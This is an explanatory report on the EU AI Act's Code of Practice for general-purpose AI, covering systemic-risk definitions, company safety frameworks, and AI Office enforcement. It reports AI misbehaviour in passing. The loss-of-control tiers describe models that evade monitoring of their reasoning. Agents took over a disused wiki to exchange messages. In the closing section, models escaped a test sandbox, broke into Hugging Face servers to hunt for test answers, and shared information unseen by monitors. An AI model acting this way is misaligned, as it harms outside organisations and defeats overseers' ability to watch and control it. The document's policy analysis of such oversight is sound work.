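Some Frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may advance its models' capabilities because competitors have released potentially unsafe models. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office seems to have had little room to be more permissive, because the Code does not mention these clauses and Measure 4.2 lets a company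 proceed only if it finds its own model's risks acceptable.

### The Model Report

The Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the signatory sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The full report includes:

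- how the company built the model, how people will use it and which rules it should follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation)
- the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold
- the estimated risks, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
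- all evaluation results that matter for systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations, the Security Goal and the measures that meet it
- any available reports by outside evaluators
- a general description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

Stating when the justification would fail is especially useful because it commits the company in advance. Company C might write that its reasoning no longer holds if someone steals a vetted firm's account. It would then have to update the report within a reasonable time if that happened. When the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model better hacking tools, it must finish the new assessment and the update before the changed model reaches the market. The company need not make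 the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if that model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

Even with all this material, the AI Office may struggle to compare companies. GovAI notes that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and recommends a standard format for reporting how much uplift a model gives in biology. It also wants companies to report how well their safeguards resist misuse. The Code already requires them to describe their safeguards' limitations, but one company could do this with a page of cautious prose and another with the success rate of each attack its testers tried.

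The company must keep its supporting records for at least 10 years after release. If it has to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, it can remove commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker.

### Responsibility within the company

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. In Company C, a risk committee of the board could oversee the work, and the head of research, whose team creates the risk, would manage that risk. A chief risk officer would support and monitor the head of research's work, and the head of internal audit would check the system and report to the board. A company counts as having met Measure 8.1 if it follows the Code's detailed version of this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks. Among other things, that version requires that the chief risk officer not also run research or products.

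The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the commitment doesn't give the risk officer a veto over releases. Company C's executives could overrule the officer, though the company must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed.

Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include staff feeling able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The chairs of the Code thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and in July 2025 they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblowing channel.

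The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and recommends what companies should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The analysis draws on the wording and purpose of the measures, related law, the principle of proportionality and practice in other safety-critical industries. A checklist is especially useful here because evidence about responsibility is easy to fake. A company can quickly draw an organisation chart, but it takes longer to show that the risk officer has a budget and sees the test results.

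### Serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents whether or not they have identified a systemic risk. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law. The time runs from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A single death therefore triggers a report, although it would hardly make a risk systemic. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) pointed out that misbehaviour without demonstrable harm has no obvious deadline, after OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused website to exchange messages.

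### When the duties shrink

The Code's principle of proportionality allows a shorter assessment and less documentation when the danger is small, and the recitals set a fairly definite test for this. A signatory will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something simpler. If a few automated tests showed beyond doubt that Company C's model had no useful knowledge of radiological weapons, the company could keep that part of the report short, but it would have to do more if the results were merely encouraging.

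The relief for "similarly safe or safer" models, which also removes the need for outside evaluators, applies separately to each risk. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can apply similar mitigations to the smaller models and rely on that work. A smaller model that qualifies for every identified risk needs no six-monthly update. The company does not have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's report, but it must still write the report, explain the comparison and keep the risks acceptable.

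If the larger model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the larger model lost its status because its safeguards failed and the smaller model uses the same ones. Measure 4.2 still applies during that period, so a company that found the smaller model's risks unacceptable would have to act before continuing.

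Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, can shorten the Model Report as far as their capacity requires, give oversight to a single board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and finding outside evaluators. They must still assess and mitigate the same risks, which is sensible because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Small firms can also start from the example Framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, though they would have to supply the judgements about their own models.

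### From the wording of Article 3(65) to the duties

The table shows how the Code applies each phrase of the definition. "None of its own" means the phrase helps decide which models or risks the Code covers, but requires no separate work once a risk is in the assessment.

| Phrase in Article 3(65) | Provision of the Code | Resulting duty | Who sets the level | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
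| "a risk" | Measures 3.4 and 4.1; Commitments 5 and 6 | Estimate probability and severity, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and mitigate it if not | The signatory | Estimates, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risk |
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Appendices 1.2 to 1.4; Measures 3.2 and 4.1 | Evaluate the model's capabilities and set tiers or other criteria | The Code for the four specified risks; the signatory for other risks and for all tiers | Evaluation results, samples and the Framework |
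| "of general-purpose AI models" | Glossary entry for "model" | **None of its own** | The Act and the Commission | Notification under Article 52 |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | Appendix 1.2.1 | **None of its own** | The signatory, for risks outside the four | Whatever the signatory includes in its account of how it identified risks |
| "due to their reach" | Appendices 1.2.2 and 1.3.3 | **None of its own** | The signatory | Expected use of the model |
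| "actual or reasonably foreseeable" | Measures 2.2 and 3.5 | Write scenarios and monitor the model after release | The signatory | Results of risk modelling; updated Model Reports |
| "negative effects on" the five protected interests | Appendix 1.1; Measure 2.1 | Look for risks of all five types | The Code for the types; the signatory for the risks it identifies | Description of the search |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | Appendix 1.2.1 | **None of its own** | The signatory, for risks outside the four | Whatever the signatory includes in its account of how it identified risks |

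The AI Office therefore receives far more evidence about what a model can do than about how much damage it could cause in the EU. Company C would have to submit every relevant hacking test and its estimate that an attack would hit 2,000 to 10,000 businesses. But Measure 3.4 covers the severity of harm in general, and the Code does not clearly require the company to say how many of those businesses are in the EU.

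## How providers have filled in the definition

Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for severe harm, so each signatory has had to write its own definition. By late 2026, the leading American developers largely agreed on which risks to cover, but they described severe harm and tested for it differently. The clearest figures in their documents closely match those in California's SB 53.

### Signatories and refusals

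Euronews reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed and noted that the Code's Frameworks build on the company's existing safety policy.

Companies can sign at any time. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Several early signatories were no longer listed, including Accexible, which the Commission had still listed in April. All the companies named above were still listed.

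Most of the 21 signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission lets companies sign the Safety and Security chapter even if they have no such model and do not intend to develop one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI seem the most likely to have duties under the chapter now.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supports AI safety, according to Reuters, but accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta rejected the whole Code because it thought the rules would restrict innovation, and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer was on the list in August 2025 or in September 2026.

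Meta has a safety framework even though it refused to sign the Code. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several developers' frameworks with the Code's measures. It found no frameworks from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI had published a framework about three weeks after announcing that it would sign, but the framework did not name a body to oversee risk, a responsibility that Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign.

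### Frameworks written for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety policy and a second document written to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the closest of these to a framework written for the EU. It serves as both the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires and the framework that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains its voluntary policy and may define catastrophic risk differently. For the EU, OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk.

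Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply, it said, with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in areas such as AI development. The compliance framework adds cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation. Regulation therefore seems to have widened what Anthropic formally assesses, although Anthropic was already studying some of these risks outside its policy.

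Google has a single document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 is dated 17 April. The *Frontier Safety Framework* uses much of the Code's vocabulary, including "high-impact capabilities", a model's propensities and affordances, and changes that could "materially undermine" Google DeepMind's reasons for accepting a risk.

The table compares these documents with a template by METR, the evaluation organisation, which any developer may copy.

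| Framework | Coverage of the four specified risks | Severe harm | Tiers | Risks beyond the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | All four | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Three each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation | None named |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework*, December 2025, as Anthropic described it in July 2026 | All four, with sabotage by AI alongside loss of control | Has to cover SB 53's catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Tiers for its risk categories, at least two of them for manipulation | None named; Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately |
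| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber and manipulation; loss of control falls under "machine learning R&D and misalignment" | Words only: "severe" and "significant" | Critical levels in all four domains, lower "tracked" levels in two | None named; Google DeepMind continues to look for others |
| METR, template, August 2025 | All four | More than 100 deaths, for chemical and biological weapons only | One for cyber, one for chemical and biological weapons, two for loss of control; manipulation left blank | For the company to add |

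None of the three companies names a fifth systemic risk in its framework. This fits what Hacker and colleagues predicted, that providers would pay little attention to risks outside the list of four. It doesn't prove them right, because a signatory looks for further risks model by model and reports the results in the Model Report, most of which stays confidential. But if a company had concluded that discrimination, for example, was a systemic risk for all its models, its framework would probably include tiers or other criteria for it.

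### Severe harm in numbers and in words

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. These figures match California's SB 53, except that SB 53 also counts serious injuries. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends the SB 53 definition for American law, so the Californian figures could become a common industry standard.

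The Californian threshold fits Article 3(65) badly, although a shared number would make it easier to compare companies. The threshold applies only to single incidents. If criminals used a model to defraud 200,000 people of €10,000 each, the victims would lose €2 billion, which is surely a significant impact on the market, but no single incident would come near the threshold. It also doesn't work for a rigged election, which may cause no deaths and no obvious financial loss. OpenAI avoids some of these problems by writing that its definition "includes" events that meet the threshold, which leaves room for others. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would treat an attack that killed 30 people as severe.

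Google DeepMind defines harm only in words. It defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, for "significant" risks that may arise from less capable models. The word "significant" may echo the "significant impact" in Article 3(65). Google DeepMind's framework now covers harm that is serious but short of catastrophic, which a definition based on SB 53 does not. So far it has set tracked levels only for CBRN and for machine learning research and misalignment.

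The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. OpenAI's figures are not such thresholds, because they set no limit on probability.

### Harmful manipulation

Companies have differed most on manipulation. OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. Google DeepMind added it that September. Anthropic did not mention it when announcing its compliance framework in December 2025, but had included it by July 2026. All three companies now list it, and the Code is the most likely common reason, since it requires signatories to cover the risk.

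OpenAI has done the least on manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has published no tiers for it. The Code requires signatories to make these estimates and define tiers for all four risks. The full Framework that OpenAI owes the AI Office may contain more, though it would be odd to keep finished tiers private while telling the public that the work was at an early stage.

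OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is partly right, because a campaign leaves traces, such as hundreds of accounts asking for similar posts, that no test before release could reveal. But monitoring is a safeguard, and the Code also asks providers to assess how much more capable of manipulation the model has become. Monitoring for campaigns would also probably miss a long private conversation in which a model misleads one minister, and the Code's entry on manipulation covers high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI's definition mentions only influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

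Google DeepMind's definition is closer to the Code's. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed a new set of evaluations, some with human participants.

Anthropic appears to test instead whether a model can run an influence operation. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a digest of the company's published material, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model simulated social media tools and assessed it on criteria that included posting at realistic times and adapting content to the situation. The model did not reach tier 2 for harmful manipulation.

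A test with human participants can show whether a model changes people's minds, and a simulated campaign shows whether it can organise one. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The Code's entry seems to require both, because it covers persuasion and the targeting of large populations. Until companies run both tests, a low tier at Anthropic and a low level at Google DeepMind won't be equivalent.

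### Loss of control

OpenAI defines loss of control in nearly the same words as the Code but adds autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This addition is more concrete than anything in the Code's entry. It would leave out a model that ran a shop and merely sold goods at a loss. A model that stole $20 would meet the description, but OpenAI's general requirement of severe harm should exclude that case.

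OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks reliably but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many ways of detecting misbehaviour, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control.

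Each tier combines skill at work with skill at concealment, which may not develop together. A model that matched experts on month-long projects but was poor at concealment would exceed tier 1 without meeting the description of tier 2. OpenAI could place it in either tier, and the safeguards might depend on that choice. OpenAI acknowledges that these tiers may change substantially, except for the parts on AI self-improvement, which it does not call exploratory.

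Google DeepMind has no category called loss of control. In version 3.1 of its framework, it merged misalignment with machine learning research and development. The Critical Capability Levels in this domain receive the strictest treatment. They concern a model's ability to greatly accelerate AI research, which could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Stealth (a model's ability to hide from its overseers) and situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances) have only a tracked level, which receives less strict treatment.

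Anthropic's voluntary policy also has a threshold for automated research, and METR's template has a tier for it. Companies have kept measuring automated AI research even though the Code's drafters dropped it as a separate risk, probably because it is easier to test than misalignment. A company can time its own researchers with and without the model, and Google DeepMind uses evidence of its own progress in this way. But research ability is weak evidence of whether a model would resist correction, so measuring it covers only part of the Code's entry.

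### Differences in scope and acceptance

OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the danger is that they circumvent oversight. Google DeepMind requires sufficient safeguards against misuse only before external release. Both rules are narrower than Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may not continue to develop or use a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The difference is probably small for misuse, because outsiders would have to steal an unreleased model to misuse it. It matters more for loss of control, because internal use may be the most dangerous setting.

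OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, but the Code normally requires outside evaluators for every systemic risk. OpenAI may well meet the requirement in practice, though it has not promised to in its public summary.

Google DeepMind considers competitors when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It also accepts weaker protection against theft of a model's parameters when it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The Code has no such balancing test. In July 2026, the AI Office advised against routine use of arguments about competitors. Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework three months earlier, and says it was still the latest version in late July. *Google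 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considered the new version an improvement overall but found its section on governance thin and its decisions too dependent on internal judgement.

### Biological risk and the problem of comparison

Companies have more experience of testing in biology than in any other field, but GovAI reported in October 2026 that their results there are not comparable across companies. It attributed this to the considerable discretion that the current requirements give providers. It added that outsiders have little insight into how companies monitor new findings about biological risk, escalate them and act on them.

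Part of the problem is that providers use different baselines. OpenAI's second CBRN tier is for models that, compared with the tools available in 2021, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Amazon's researchers compared their model with a search engine, and Reflection compared its Beam model with a free Chinese one. The same model could help much more than the tools of 2021, somewhat more than a current search engine that may itself use AI, and no more than the best free model.

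OpenAI's choice is the best of these for measuring absolute danger, because the baseline is fixed. But it gives little information about what a particular release adds today, which matters when a company is deciding whether withholding the model would do any good. A company could easily report both figures.

Frameworks also differ in which weapons they cover. OpenAI's second and third CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that it cannot study them fully outside a classified setting. METR leaves radiological weapons out of its tier because it expects them to kill relatively few people. In the Amazon study, however, the model gave material help only with radiological attacks. Low expected deaths are a good reason to give a risk less attention, but a signatory still has to assess it.

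GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include better tests and reports, as well as procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents. Some of its proposals depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. The standard format it wants for reporting uplift would be especially hard to establish without the Office, since no company can impose one on its competitors.

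### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matches companies' practices with the Code's safety measures. Two of its researchers, Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos, then worked with four others on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. That study scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

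Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the same comparison for each part of the assessment, beside the closest part of the Code.

| Part of the assessment | Closest part of the Code | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Commitment 2 | 16% | 47% |
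| Analysing and evaluating risks | Commitments 3 and 4 | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Commitments 5 and 6 | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Commitment 8 | 20% | 75% |

These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. The researchers used their own standard, and they checked whether a company had made a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They published the scores in December 2025, before OpenAI's new framework and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

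Still, the Code directly addresses several of the weakest areas. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks, which Measure 2.1 requires of signatories. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit, although the Code's model arrangement for responsibility includes both. Safeguards against loss of control were often little more than research plans.

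The gap in governance is the easiest to close. The 12 companies' best governance practices combined come to 75%, four companies have at least mentioned a risk officer or a similar role, and appointing one requires no scientific advance. The gap in risk analysis is harder to close, because the companies' best practices combined come to only 39%.

The researchers also found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell these changes from sensible revisions. OpenAI has since committed to publishing a changelog within 30 days of any material change to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, describing the change and the reasons for it. This makes weakened commitments easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

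### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter and presents a Framework for an imaginary company. It is probably the most useful public illustration of how the chapter's requirements fit together, but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. The November 2025 revision also covers SB 53, a California law, and marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

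Even METR had to correct its account of the definition of systemic risk. In August 2025, its criteria for selecting further risks included advanced capabilities and significant impact at scale, but omitted the third essential characteristic, that the impact can spread across the value chain. In November, METR added this characteristic and removed a sentence that had described the four specified risks by features such as cascading effects and asymmetric impact, which are only contributing characteristics.

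The template's main strength is that it ties each tier to named safeguards, as GovAI recommends. A model reaches the CBRN tier if its expert-level guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the company must verify the identity of users who want access to its advanced chemical and biological abilities. It must also confirm that thousands of hours of attempted attacks have not produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. In its public summary, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but doesn't link any of them to a tier.

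Some of METR's tiers quickly became outdated. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview's success in AISI's simulated 20-hour attack suggests that the strongest models have passed this tier, though that exercise had no defenders. METR presumes that models comparable in biology to Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, have reached its CBRN tier, so the leading companies would need a higher CBRN tier too. A company that copied METR's template unchanged would probably break the Code's rule that at least one tier must be beyond its models' current abilities.

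METR goes further than the Code on risks outside the list of four. Its imaginary company explains in its public model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If a real signatory did the same, outsiders could see if it had excluded intimate images or discrimination, and could challenge its reasons.

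## How the AI Office checks providers' judgements

A provider that leaves a risk out of its assessment or sets its tiers too high may have to explain itself to the AI Office, though it seldom has to do so publicly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. By early December, the Commission had sent questions to several companies but had not announced a formal evaluation, an order or a fine.

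### The Commission's powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence, with fines behind them.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information, such as Model Reports and test results. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete answer.

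Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert, which requires a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code.

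Under an implementing regulation in force since 10 August, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months. This could complicate appointments, since the people best qualified to test these models often work for the companies that build them.

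Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to take measures, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission can instead hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the law.

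Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the file on request. It normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

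Two fictional providers from earlier sections illustrate how the AI Office might use these powers. Company A tested only how realistic its model's pictures were, then decided that non-consensual intimate images were not a systemic risk. Company C is releasing a model that is good at hacking. Suppose it has set its cyber tiers so high that the model needs hardly any safeguards.

| Power | Against Company A, which read "systemic" too narrowly | Against Company C, which set its tiers too high |
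|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Ask why it measured realism and ignored ease of use | Ask for the risk estimate and safety margin behind each tier |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Have ordinary people try to make such pictures with A's model and with free ones | Repeat the simulated attacks with better tools and more computing |
| Order measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, if the evaluation supports treating the risk as systemic | Require C to limit the hacking abilities to vetted firms |
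| Impose a fine (Article 101) | Fine it for failing to assess a systemic risk | Fine it for failing to mitigate one |

Company A could argue that intimate images fall outside the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), and the Commission would have to win that argument before it could order the company to do anything about them. Company C could not use that defence, because nobody disputes that large-scale cyberattacks are a systemic risk. It could instead argue that neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on acceptable risk, and that it has justified its own limit. In both cases, the fine would be for breaking Article 55 of the Act, and breaking the Code would only be evidence of that.

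### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, confirmed to Euractiv that week that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time, which fits Mätzler's date.

Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about security and safety, but she did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to everyone because it had already been in close contact with some providers for months. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

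According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

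None of these topics concerns how a provider decided which risks are systemic or where it set its tiers. They are a sensible place for a new regulator to start, because it can judge a security measure without settling the meaning of "significant impact". Signatories should also have already sent the Office their Frameworks. But this choice of topics means the definition has not yet been tested publicly.

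The Commission may read the definition more widely than the Code's list of four specified risks. Its enforcement announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives those four as examples of large-scale harm and adds "threats to fundamental rights". A press release creates no duties, and the Commission may only have been paraphrasing Article 3(65). Still, a provider that has never looked at discrimination should probably expect a question about it. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights is among the bodies that have called for strong enforcement of AI rules.

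### From August to December

On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

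In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later.

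In November the Commission asked both companies more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news service Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about risk assessments is the most relevant to tiers, because a company that changed its assessment after an incident has to explain what was wrong with the old one.

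Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further. Their open letter called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, such as their use of computing power and their evaluation results. The second request seems more urgent, because a fine based on unchecked documents would be easy to contest, and the Commission could not tell from those documents whether a company had understated a risk by mistake or on purpose.

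Four months without a fine is not slow by EU standards. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms under the Digital Services Act, but, as Christoph points out, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. He suggested in May that the AI Office ask every signatory to show how it was keeping its commitments, so that gaps would be found before they became normal practice. The Commission chose to be more selective on safety questions, which saves work but probably makes it harder to see when one provider defines a risk differently from the rest.

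### Staff and outside evaluators

In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days after that, the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Some people may be counted in more than one of these figures.

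If about 40 people work on systemic risk and more than 15 providers have models in the tier, the Office has two or three people for each provider. They have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports from companies with thousands of employees. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph summarises, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can use outside experts to cover some of the shortage, but they are also scarce.

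The Office has started to work on that problem. Its July workshop dealt with the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, and it has planned another for January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The questions include:

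- whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, along with its training data and incident records
- how long an evaluation should last, and who settles disputes about its scope
- what the evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact it
- whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators

Embedded evaluators could see judgements that a Model Report leaves out, such as a decision to drop a scenario that staff had discussed. The workshop might also change what providers have to do, even if the Code stays the same. Article 55(1) requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If experts come to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, a provider that relies on short tests through a public interface will find its methods harder to defend.

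Before August, the Commission could only ask providers for access to their models. Stan describes a months-long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A decision under Article 92 must now set a deadline for access, and the Commission can fine a provider for blocking an evaluation even if its model turns out to be safe.

### A test case: the intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. They were looking for the answers to a security test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

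#### What the AI Office knew

Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's monitoring missed how copies of the models were sharing information with one another, and that staff discovered this only about two months later, because of an unrelated outage. He relies on a presentation that two OpenAI employees gave in August.

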